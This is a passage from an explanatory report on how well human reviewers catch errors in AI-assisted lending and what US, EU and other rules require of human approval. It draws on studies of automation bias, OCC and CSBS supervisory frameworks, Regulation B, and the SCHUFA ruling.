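A third of the participants decided alone. Another third got advice from a "generic" AI that considered gender and nationality and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The rest got advice from a "fair" AI that used neither. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

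The warning didn't make people more cautious. Participants followed the two systems equally often, in about 55 percent of cases according to a summary by Gaudeul and colleagues, compared with the 50 percent expected from a coin toss. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI, but participants with AI earned no more than those without it.

Even this weak influence changed who received the money. Participants without AI tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic AI, they favoured men instead of women. The final choices therefore reflected the generic AI's bias as well as some of the participants' own. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. However, those preferences affected choices just as much when participants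 had no AI, so the experiment shows that people kept their biases, not that AI made them worse. A choice between two strangers for a few euros is also much simpler than a real credit decision.

Older studies of lending found similar results. Liu examined more than 30,000 small-business loans that a Chinese lender made between 2011 and 2015. According to Chen and colleagues, a machine-learning model would have outperformed the loan officers, partly because the officers used less numerical information and gave too much weight to striking figures. Chen and colleagues also cite research on car loans in which human underwriters did worse than a machine, partly because they underpriced loans to win business.

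Bankers don't always misuse the power to override AI. In *My Advisor, Her AI, and Me*, a field experiment with a large European savings bank, bankers worked with AI on investment advice, and the results contradicted the fear that they would override it inefficiently. Investment advice differs from lending, though, because banks don't usually set approval targets for their advisers.

### Doctors who checked AI-written drafts

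Reviewing an AI-written credit memo is much like reviewing an AI-written reply to a patient. According to the PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The doctors could edit each draft before "sending" it.

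Between 13 and 15 of the doctors failed to deal with the errors properly, a success rate of only 25 to 35 percent, reports epocrates, a medical reference service. Doctors sent 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts unedited, so they must have edited some others without fixing the problem. All but one sent at least one reply containing an error, according to Medical Economics, yet 75 percent considered the drafts safe. The sample is small, and the doctors may have been less careful because no real patient was waiting for an answer. But more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, and people may check even less closely when errors are rarer.

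Confident advice can also mislead experts about things they would otherwise get right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 80 to 20 percent. A bank could create the same false confidence by starting a trial with its simplest files.

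The people who are easiest to mislead may also gain the most from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from a language model improved less experienced doctors' diagnoses but not specialists'. Biased suggestions greatly reduced the improvement. Giving an AI tool to a bank's junior analysts may therefore improve their work on ordinary files but worsen it on files the tool gets wrong.

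Human review is far more effective for some kinds of error than others. *For the record*, a review of speech software in healthcare, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in machine-transcribed notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. It probably helps that speech recognition often produces wrong words that look odd. Omissions are harder to find, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. In the manufacturer's memo, a DSCR of 12.5 would look wrong to any banker, but a DSCR of 1.25 would look normal even if the memo never mentioned the fire.

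### Why reviewers miss errors

According to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice and to overlook problems that the system did not flag. An approver makes the first mistake by accepting the AI's classification of the insurance payment as ordinary income. They might make the second by failing to ask about lawsuits because the AI's list of risks doesn't include any.

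Better AI can make human review worse. For an older experiment, reported in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to assess 44 CVs each for a job that needed mathematical ability. He compared their assessments with the candidates' test scores. He randomly varied the quality of the AI that advised the recruiters and told them which kind they had. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each CV, accepted its choice more readily and judged candidates less accurately than those with the weaker one. The difference came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

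Dell'Acqua explains this with a simple model. Checking takes effort, which he measures as a fraction, *C*, of the value of a correct decision. A person who checks always finds the right answer and gets a payoff of 1 − *C*. A person who accepts the AI's answer gets an average payoff equal to the probability that it is right, so people check only when that probability is below 1 − *C*. If *C* is 0.1 and the AI is 88 percent likely to be right, the reviewer checks and catches every error. If the AI is 92 percent likely to be right, the reviewer accepts its answer and is wrong 8 percent of the time. Accuracy then recovers only as the AI gets close to being right every time. Real reviewers miss some errors even when they check, but they have the same incentive.

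Time pressure makes checking harder. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises research on aviation, medicine and the military which found that people skip independent checks most often when they have a lot on their minds. High volume also discourages checking. If 2 percent of files contain an error, an approver who handles 40 files a day will see about four faulty ones in a five-day week, and will learn from the other 196 that checking is a waste of time.

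Many reviewers also can't check much of the AI's work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI's answer when it is harder to confirm independently. An approver who receives a memo without the accounts can check only its arithmetic. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's interviews also complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the AI's had been correct. In lending, reviewers may have to wait a year to find out, and by then someone else is responsible for the loan.

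Disagreeing with the AI can also be bad for a reviewer's career. Hlophe writes in an opinion piece that when a loan defaults, a reviewer who overrode the AI's recommendation has to explain why they ignored expensive technology, whereas the system gets the blame if the reviewer followed it. Hlophe has no measurements, but the incentive is easy to recognise. The professionals that Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed likewise put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

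The Chinese lender, by contrast, pushed its officers to approve loans. It had hired them because the AI refused too many people, and it set them approval targets, so they gained from overriding refusals but not approvals. Reviewers' incentives can help a bank predict which errors they will miss.

### Can weaker review leave fewer errors?

A bank can have fewer errors even if its reviewers become less attentive, as long as the AI makes few enough mistakes. The table uses invented error rates for 1,000 files. The 30 percent catch rate is close to what the doctors achieved with AI drafts.

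| Who prepares the files | Files with a material error | Share that reviewers catch | Faulty files that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with attentive reviewers | 50 (5%) | 60% | 20 |
| AI, with less attentive reviewers | 20 (2%) | 30% | 14 |
| A less accurate AI, with the same reviewers | 40 (4%) | 30% | 28 |

In the second row, review is half as effective as before, but 14 faulty files remain instead of 20. Even if reviewers caught nothing, the bank would be no worse off than under the old process. In the third row, they would have to catch half of the errors to match the old process. With a catch rate of 30 percent, AI leaves fewer faulty files than the old process only if its error rate is below about 2.9 percent. A bank therefore needs to measure both the AI's error rate and its reviewers' catch rate on its own files.

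Medical researchers have compared people working with and without AI on data extraction, their equivalent of financial spreading. In *OphthoACR (Ophthalmology Automated Chart Review)*, people who reviewed eye patients' records by hand were 82 percent accurate, while people helped by AI were 97 percent accurate. In a pilot in *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, two researchers extracting data from clinical trials were 85 percent accurate with AI and 80 percent without it, and they took 27 percent less time with AI.

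*Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, published in August 2026, also found that people with AI were faster and at least as accurate. AI helped most with easily overlooked details, such as a family history of cancer. The paper's explanation is that people searching many notes under time pressure may stop at the first plausible value or miss the detail altogether. An analyst reading 80 pages of accounts for mentions of one-off income has the same problem.

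Results were weaker in *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a test on studies in health economics, where AI-assisted extraction was only 73 percent accurate on average and a quarter of the cost figures were wrong. Lenders should also be careful with the better results, since most of these tasks involve finding a fact that appears somewhere in the record. That is similar to copying the manufacturer's depreciation, but not to deciding whether its insurance payment will recur.

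The count also doesn't show whether the errors share a cause. If the 20 errors under the old process are unrelated, about ten of those borrowers look safer than they are. If the AI's 14 errors all come from treating insurance payments as regular income, all 14 borrowers look safer than they are. The bank would then have fewer faulty files but more loans that it should have questioned.

Errors in the other direction could be just as concentrated. If the AI mistakes seasonal businesses' quiet months for falling sales, all 14 errors will affect borrowers such as farm suppliers and seaside hotels. The bank might refuse them loans year after year while its overall accuracy improves.

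The catch rate may also vary. Reviewers will find most of the insurance cases if they know about the problem, and almost none if they don't. A team that catches 30 percent of errors on average can catch nearly every misplaced minus sign and miss every insurance payment.

### What could make review work better

In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and found that researchers had argued for most safeguards without measuring them. These researchers often called for human oversight without specifying who should review, what evidence reviewers should have, or what power they should have to overrule. The evidence for the remedies below is uneven, and much of it comes from outside lending.

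**Planted test errors.** A bank can plant ordinary mistakes as well as altered documents. The study of doctors used this method and found a problem that the doctors' own opinions would not have revealed. If a bank plants 40 errors and reviewers catch 12, the estimated catch rate is 30 percent, and the true rate is probably between about 18 and 45 percent. The errors should include misclassified income and missing facts as well as wrong digits, and the bank has to remove them before anyone acts on the file. Planted errors measure attention well. To find out whether they also improve it, a bank could tell only some teams that tests are coming.

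A bank also needs to decide in advance what it will do if a test shows that its reviewers miss mistakes. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, argues that if tests show human oversight failing to prevent harm, nobody should rely on it. For the insurance payment, the bank could have software send every file that mentions an insurance claim to a specialist, instead of expecting approvers to notice.

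In a **blind second review**, the reviewer reaches a conclusion before seeing the AI's. Asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance, according to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*. An analyst who calculates a DSCR of 1.15 from the manufacturer's accounts will want to know why the AI has 1.25, a reason to look that they wouldn't have if they had started from the AI's figure.

Medical researchers have long assigned two people to data extraction. *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, 2024) describes two standard methods: both people extract the data independently, or one extracts it and the other verifies it. The independent method costs more because it repeats the whole job, and applying it to every file would cancel most of the savings from AI. A bank could reserve it for a random sample and for large loans.

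A second AI costs less than a human reviewer, but it needs precise instructions. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) had two models review scientific papers containing 145 errors that the researchers had inserted. With ordinary instructions, the models found only a small fraction of the errors. Adding one sentence that told them to verify the content roughly doubled the number they found. Both models are well behind current ones, but precise instructions probably still matter, because a model asked to "review this memo" may comment on its style without opening the accounts.

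**Source pages before the AI's conclusion.** The evidence is stronger for making the AI's answer easy to check than for adding explanations. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations increased over-reliance, and other research in which they reduced it because checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task alone. An article in The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations even after being told how the algorithm worked. The lending evaluators in Wang and colleagues' experiment did benefit from seeing reasons, but those reasons were about the specific applicant, so the evaluators could compare them with the file.

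For a spread, this favours showing the source page before the AI's figure, not only beside it. Background about the case may help even more. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but information about the patient's context did. A loan officer's note that a machine was destroyed by fire in March might help an approver more than another paragraph of AI reasoning.

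**Tracking overrides.** A record of overrides can show whether disagreeing with the AI helps, provided that it includes the AI's recommendation, the reviewer's decision and reason, and the loan's outcome. Sachan and colleagues propose storing the model's output and the expert's final decision together in a record that nobody can alter unnoticed. Their design is meant to assign responsibility, and they have not shown that it improves decisions. The study of the Chinese lender is better evidence for the value of such records, because without them nobody could have discovered that officers did worse when they had personal ties to the borrower.

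The override rate alone is a poor target, because a bank that demands more overrides could get the excessive disagreement that worsened decisions in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Loan outcomes are also an incomplete measure, because a bank never finds out whether a borrower it refused would have repaid. It can fill part of that gap by having a second person re-examine a sample of refusals.

Sending files to reviewers who know the borrower's industry might help more than limiting how many files each person reviews. A limit helps if tired people check less, but fatigue had the smallest effect of the problems that Chen and colleagues measured. Difficult applications cost the lender about three times as much. The lender's officers spent about half an hour with each applicant, though, so volume could have a larger effect where an approver has three minutes. Extra time would help only if the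 approver has the accounts to check.

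## What do US rules require?

No general federal rule requires loans to be approved by a person. US law mostly lets lenders choose how they decide, but it forbids them to discriminate and requires them to tell refused applicants why. In 2026 federal bank regulators published guidance on models and on AI. The guidance affects what examiners ask, but it doesn't bind banks.

### Law and guidance

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) fills in the details through Regulation B. Both bind lenders, and an applicant can sue a lender that breaks them. Supervisory guidance only describes what regulators consider good practice and what their examiners look for, so a bank does not break the law just by departing from it.

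Banks still take guidance seriously because examiners visit regularly, read loan files and can make formal criticisms. One such criticism is the "matter requiring attention", a problem that the bank must correct. The OCC and the FDIC narrowed the grounds for it from 2 November 2026. According to *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, an examiner must now find either an actual violation of banking law or an imprudent practice that meets a test of material financial risk. A possible future violation is not enough.

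An examiner who finds that a bank's approvers accept nearly every AI-written memo within a minute can raise the concern, but would need to connect the habit to a violation or a large enough financial risk before formally criticizing the bank. Senator Elizabeth Warren has urged the regulators to reverse policy changes that curb examiners' powers, saying the changes would leave banks more vulnerable to cyber threats, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

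The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in May 2025 that regulators had mostly applied their existing rules to AI (PYMNTS, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI*, 2026).

### The April 2026 guidance on models

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 26-2, covers the losses a bank can suffer from relying on a faulty or misused model. The agencies write that they will not criticise a bank for not complying with it, but in a footnote they keep the power to act over violations of law and unsafe practices that result from poor model management.

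The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates. Simple arithmetic doesn't count, and neither does software that follows fixed rules with no such theory behind them. Another footnote leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The definition sorts a lender's tools roughly as follows:

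| Tool | Within the guidance? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring model | Yes | It estimates the risk of default statistically |
| Spreadsheet formula for the DSCR | No | Simple arithmetic |
| Rule that sends a DSCR below 1.20 to an underwriter | No | Fixed rule |
| Older spreading tool based on machine learning | Unclear | The guidance includes non-generative AI, but the tool may not produce "quantitative estimates" |
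| Language model that spreads accounts and drafts the memo | No | Generative AI |
| AI agent that requests documents and assembles the file | No | Agentic AI |

So the guidance covers the scoring model behind an automatic $3,000 consumer loan, but not the language model that spreads the accounts and drafts the memo for an $80 million credit line. It may also treat two tools with the same purpose differently. A bank that uses an older machine-learning tool for spreading has to consider whether it counts as a model. If the bank switches to a language model, the footnote excludes the new tool, even though it may be harder to test.

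Banks still need controls for generative AI despite the exclusion. The same footnote leaves each bank to determine suitable controls for any tool outside the guidance through its own risk management and governance practices. It doesn't specify those controls, so two banks could buy the same spreading software and test it very differently.

The guidance can also apply to a spreading tool indirectly, because the agencies count the quality of a model's inputs as a source of risk. Suppose a language model treats the manufacturer's $100,000 insurance gain as regular income and passes a cash flow of $1.2 million to the bank's statistical rating model. The people who test the rating model then have a reason to check where that figure came from. The agencies also want banks to consider errors that affect several models at once, as a spreading mistake can.

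A bank normally validates a covered model before using it. That involves examining the design, comparing the model's estimates with what later happened, and monitoring it as conditions change. If a scoring model gave 10,000 borrowers an average default risk of 2 percent, about 200 of them should default. If 350 do, the bank should consider adjusting or rebuilding the model. A credit memo can't be tested this way, because a borrower may repay even if the memo left out the fire. To test a memo-writing tool, the bank has to compare a sample of memos with the source documents.

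Good practice also includes what the agencies call "effective challenge", in which objective experts examine a model critically and get it changed where necessary. They need to understand the model, be independent enough to criticise it, and have enough standing for the bank to act on their criticism. Overriding a single score doesn't qualify, because the same faulty model will score the next applicant. A team would qualify if it studied 500 overrides, found that the model underrates seasonal businesses and had the model corrected.

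The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Old National Bank is well above that level, while the parent of Customers Bank is slightly below it. Smaller banks are not automatically exempt, because the guidance may still be relevant to those with many complex models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, so those models now fall under the general principles for all models.

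In the same bulletin, the OCC wrote that the three agencies would "in the near future" publish a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. Such a request collects comments and creates no rules. CRA (2026), a consultancy, still described the agencies' request as planned in July, and there is no clear sign that they had published it by early December. The FDIC has issued its own request that mentions AI agents, but it concerns examinations of banks' IT, not their lending.

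### What the OCC tells its examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published Bulletin 2026-54 and a framework for examining banks' use of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. It was the first framework specific to AI from a federal bank regulator, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The framework deals mainly with the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out, and the OCC (2026) lists credit decisions first among the uses.

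The framework creates no new requirements. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the document. It mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. Several law firms still advise banks to prepare for questions based on it. The firms earn fees from this work, but their advice is reasonable because examiners have the framework in front of them.

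The document groups 16 components under six headings, which the OCC calls pillars. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* explains them, and for a tool that spreads accounts they lead to questions like these:

| Pillar | Question about a spreading tool |
|---|---|
| Purpose | May it only fill in the template, or also suggest a rating? |
| Risk | What happens if the cash flow is wrong? |
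| Control | What stops a doubtful figure from reaching the memo? |
| Oversight | Who monitors the tool, and who answers for it? |
| Resilience | Can the bank find and correct the affected files, and keep lending meanwhile? |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work? |

Controls should become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, with less weight given to how technically sophisticated the system is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could pose more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal text. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors that examiners may weigh: the consequences of the decision, whether it is reversible, the effect on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of its data, how well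 the bank can explain the system's output, and where the system came from.

From these factors the OCC derives four illustrative tiers. Crowell & Moring reproduce them with examples, some of which concern credit:

| Tier | Typical system | Example closest to lending |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly with some autonomy; high impact, hard to reverse | Real-time credit decisions |
| 2, high | Acts directly or weighs heavily in a decision while a person monitors it | AI-assisted underwriting |
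| 3, moderate | Supports a decision after mandatory human review; reversible | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos |
| 4, low | No direct action, no customer or financial data | General questions from employees |

The tiers separate making the credit decision from preparing the file, but not all preparation falls in the same tier. Financial spreading is not among the examples. A tool that copies figures for an analyst to check resembles the document summaries in tier 3. If it also adjusts cash flow and proposes a rating that approvers nearly always accept, it looks more like the underwriting in tier 2. A bank would prefer tier 3, since it suggests lighter controls.

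Tier 3 depends on a person reviewing the output before anyone uses it, which the OCC calls a human in the loop. In tier 2, a person may instead be "on the loop", monitoring the system with the authority and practical ability to intervene. The OCC warns against reducing either role to "a nominal click". A reviewer may need expertise, information, time and the authority to reject or stop an action, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026). Large volumes of approvals can undermine the review. An approver with three minutes per loan and no access to the accounts would lack at least time and information.

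Crowell & Moring suggests that banks keep records of approvals and interventions to show that oversight works, but these records could also show that it doesn't. For example, if an approver had a 50-page memo open for only 40 seconds, an examiner would have good reason to doubt that anyone reviewed it. A long reading time proves little, because the approver might have left the memo open without reading it. Banks would get better evidence by planting test errors and recording whether approvers catch them.

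The framework is also relevant to tools that gain influence without anyone deciding they should, as at the hypothetical bank whose spreading software began to affect risk ratings. The OCC suggests that banks write down what a system may do in terms they can test, and review a tool again before it becomes relevant to decisions. An examiner may treat activity outside the approved purpose, such as a spreading tool starting to suggest ratings, as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable.

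Ordinary validation may also not be enough for a system that gives different answers to the same question or changes whenever its supplier updates it. A bank could keep 100 sets of accounts with known answers and run them again after each update. If the DSCR changes in four of them, the bank can find out why before it uses the new version on live applications. The framework has more on suppliers, who provide many of these systems.

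An article in the National Law Review lists human approval for consequential decisions among the controls banks should consider. The OCC comes no closer than this to asking for a human approver.

### State examiners and the questions banks already receive

The OCC's framework applies to national banks, federal savings associations and federal branches of foreign banks. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Customers Bank and First Internet Bank of Indiana have state charters, so the framework does not cover two of the better-described uses of AI in lending.

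State examiners received their own version earlier, on 16 September 2026, when the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the state regulators' national organisation, published an AI framework for banks and non-bank lenders. National Law Review's *CSBS Releases Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Framework for State Examiners* describes its parts. A core guide contains opening questions, a list of documents to request and procedures for examining governance and uses of AI. A longer work programme adds detail, and an optional worksheet helps examiners rate the risk of each use. Supplements for non-bank lenders cover suppliers, models and consumer protection.

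This framework creates no new legal requirements either, and each state decides how much of it to adopt. Alabama's banking department has told its banks to expect questions about AI in examinations starting in 2027, according to National Law Review's *Alabama Banking Department Letter Previews AI Framework for 2027 Examinations*.

A bank that says it uses no AI may still face these questions. Examiners could ask for its inventories of software and suppliers, its list of approved tools and its records of recent changes, according to PYMNTS's *Exam Prep*. A supplier may have added AI in a routine update, or an analyst may be pasting a borrower's accounts into a public chatbot without permission.

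Some states have gone further in their own guidance. Michigan told financial firms in January that it expects them to keep a written AI programme and that their decisions must not be inaccurate, arbitrary or unfairly discriminatory, according to Legal 500's *CSBS Releases AI Supervisory Framework For Regulated Financial Institutions* (2026). Connecticut's banking department confirmed in September that it will review regulated firms' AI systems and how the firms govern them.

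Federal examiners had begun asking about AI before the OCC's framework came out. In June, Reuters reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas, including lending. Examiners also asked about human oversight, who has the authority to intervene, and whether the bank has a "kill switch" to shut a system down. The report, which CNA published as *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, relied on three unnamed people.

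By October the questions had moved towards AI agents. All three federal agencies were asking how banks limit agents, whether banks can audit agents' decisions, and whether humans remain involved in key decisions, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), another Reuters report. Much of the questioning concerned cyber defence, so this report is weaker evidence about lending than the June one. In both months, Reuters' sources said regulators were gathering information and not yet telling banks what to do.

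### Reasons for refusing credit

The duty to send an adverse action notice is binding, unlike any of this guidance. Regulation B also requires the reasons to be specific, so a lender can't just cite its internal policy or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. A reason such as "debt payments too high for current income" gives the applicant something to check or improve.

Regulation B covers business credit as well as consumer credit, but larger businesses have to do more to get the reasons.

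| Applicant | What the lender must do after a refusal |
|---|---|
| Consumer | Notify in writing, generally within 30 days of a completed application, with the reasons or the right to request them |
| Business with revenue of $1 million or less in the previous year | Much the same, but the lender may give the decision orally and explain the right to reasons when the business applies |
| Business with revenue above $1 million | Notify within a reasonable time, and give written reasons if the business asks in writing within 60 days |

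The manufacturer, with an operating profit of $900,000, almost certainly belongs in the last row. Suppose the AI system labels the manufacturer's nine-month accounts as a full year, and the bank refuses the loan because sales appear to have fallen by a quarter. If the manufacturer requests the reasons in time, it will learn that the bank refused the loan because of the apparent fall in sales, and can point out the mistake. Otherwise, it may never learn why it was refused.

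The reasons must also be the ones that produced the decision. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, if a scoring system made the decision, the reasons must relate to factors that the system scored. If the decision was based on human judgement, they must relate to factors in the applicant's record that the decision-maker actually reviewed. If an approver refuses the manufacturer because of a DSCR of 1.15, and a language model writes "insufficient collateral" in the notice, the notice is wrong even if the collateral is also insufficient.

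The reasons for a refusal are harder to identify when the approver relies on an AI-written memo. The approver may have refused because of a statement in the memo that the industry is risky, which the AI based on an article the approver never opened. To give accurate reasons, a lender needs a record of what the approver read and which points led to the refusal.

The CFPB has addressed AI in two circulars. In 2022 it wrote that lenders must give specific reasons even if a complex algorithm makes them hard to identify. In 2023 it added that a lender can't tick a box on the bureau's sample form if none of the listed reasons is the real one, according to HousingWire's *CFPB details legal requirements for lenders’ use of A.I*. The reasons must be specific even when they would surprise the applicant, for example because the lender used data with no obvious connection to their finances.

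The duty to give specific reasons comes from ECOA and Regulation B, which the circulars only explain. A lender would still have to give those reasons if the CFPB withdrew both circulars. Withdrawal would make it less clear how the bureau intends to apply the law to AI, and might signal that it plans to bring fewer cases.

Consumer Reports' *Key Actions State Financial Regulators Can Take to Promote Responsible Use of AI* (2025) describes widespread concern that the notices in which lenders must give reasons for their decisions are not specific enough, particularly when lenders use complex models. The consumer group wanted state regulators to review these notices and point out deficiencies.

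### Discrimination and disparate impact

ECOA forbids lenders from treating applicants differently because of characteristics such as race, sex, religion, national origin or age. Lawyers call this disparate treatment. Regulators have long also applied a disparate impact test. Under this test, a rule that looks neutral can be unlawful if it harms one group disproportionately and the lender either has no good business reason for it or could achieve the same purpose with less harm.

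Federal regulators have moved away from the disparate impact test. After industry meetings in August 2025, Fortenberry (2025) reported in *Compliance Update*, a law firm's newsletter, that examiners would no longer review banks' policies and practices for disparate impact. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed removing the test from Regulation B while keeping the ban on disparate treatment.

The change matters most for scoring models. A model that never receives an applicant's race can still disadvantage one racial group by using the applicant's school, neighbourhood or pattern of employment. Without a disparate impact test, a federal examiner has much less reason to ask whether the lender could predict defaults equally well if it left those factors out.

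The change matters less for the racial gaps that Bowen and colleagues measured in language models, because a lender whose system showed the same gaps would be treating otherwise identical applicants differently. The same could be true of a system that asks for more documents when a customer's relatives have foreign names. Applicants would still struggle to prove it, because each sees only their own file. A lender can test how its system treats otherwise identical applicants, but has less incentive to do so if examiners don't ask for the results.

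### Enforcement and new law in the states

State authorities can act where federal agencies do not. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender that used AI models to assess applicants. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact, and that one input, the average default rate at an applicant's college, disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants.

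The attorney general also alleged that Earnest automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status and sent refusal notices without accurate reasons. The settlement required the company to test its models and improve how it governs them. Because Earnest settled, no court ruled on the allegations, so the case is weaker evidence of what the law forbids than of what a state may investigate.

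The case also shows the limits of human involvement as a safeguard. The attorney general objected to Earnest training its models on arbitrary, discretionary human decisions. A human approver would not have removed that problem from the model, and people had chosen the rule on immigration status in advance.

Colorado's SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, includes a right to human review. The state's earlier AI Act had a similar right to appeal to a person, and Consumer Reports recommended that right to other states.

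This kind of review happens after a decision and does not require a person to approve every loan beforehand, which greatly reduces the workload. Suppose a lender decides 20,000 Colorado applications a year, refuses 6,000, and 5 percent of the refused applicants ask for a review. Staff would examine 300 files. At half an hour each, that would take 150 hours, compared with 10,000 hours to review every application.

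A right to request human review works better when the adverse action notice is specific, because applicants who receive only a vague explanation may not realise that anything is wrong. Someone who knows that a credit bureau has confused them with another person has a reason to ask for a review.

### When a person must approve

Federal law requires people to approve certain loans, but for reasons unrelated to AI. Regulation O, a Federal Reserve rule, covers loans to a bank's own directors, executive officers and major shareholders, and to companies they control. Once a borrower's total loans pass set limits, a majority of the board must approve the loan in advance, and any director with an interest in it must stay out of the vote. The rule is meant to prevent insiders from lending themselves the bank's money on easy terms.

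Federal rules on real estate lending also require a bank's board to approve its lending policy at least once a year. This puts people in charge of the criteria but doesn't require them to approve each loan, so a system that applied the criteria automatically could still comply.

Regulation B does not require a person to make the credit decision. Its commentary on decisions made by judgement refers to the person who makes them, but the regulation also provides for scoring systems. The lender must give accurate reasons for the decision, whether a person or a model made it.

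For most loans, the requirement for a human approver comes from the bank's own credit policy. To let AI approve the manufacturer's loan, a bank would have to change that policy, including its limits on credit authority. No general federal rule would stop it, but examiners would probably want to know how the bank had tested the system and who could switch it off.

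## What do rules in Europe, Britain and Asia require?

No general rule in the European Union, Britain, India or Singapore requires a person to approve every loan. EU and British law give individual borrowers some rights when software alone refuses them, including the right to have a person intervene. Companies have almost none of these rights. India and Singapore rely on guidance to lenders, which covers AI used for any kind of borrower, but borrowers can enforce little of it.

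The EU has two sets of rules. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, protects people whose data a lender uses. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, and most of its duties for credit don't start until December 2027.

### Automated refusals under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions* that Article 22 works as a prohibition in principle, so a borrower doesn't have to object first.

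The prohibition doesn't apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the borrower, if EU or national law allows it with suitable safeguards, or if the borrower explicitly consents. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must let the borrower ask for a person to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, a lender can't avoid it by having an employee routinely pass on the computer's answer. The employee needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and has to consider the relevant data.

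### When a score counts as the decision

The most important case for lenders is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the EU's highest court, the CJEU, and usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied it with information about her. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, it explained its method only in general terms. It argued that it merely supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

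The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, according to a summary by Michalsons, a law firm. A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a legal blog, explains that the ruling relied on a factual finding by the German court that had referred the case, which was that a low SCHUFA score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

The court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the borrower could ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA wouldn't be bound by the duty to explain automated decisions. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the ruling closes this gap by applying Article 22 to the agency as well as the lender.

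The judgment didn't make credit scores illegal. The case went back to the German court, which had to decide whether a national exemption permitted the scoring. A lender that treats the score as one factor among several, and sometimes lends to people with low scores, may fall outside the ruling.

### Does a signed AI memo count?

Suppose a self-employed baker asks a bank for €60,000. The bank's AI system reads her tax returns, works out what she can afford and drafts a credit memo recommending refusal. A loan officer reads the memo and signs it. The court in SCHUFA did not decide this exact situation, so the answer has to be inferred from its reasoning.

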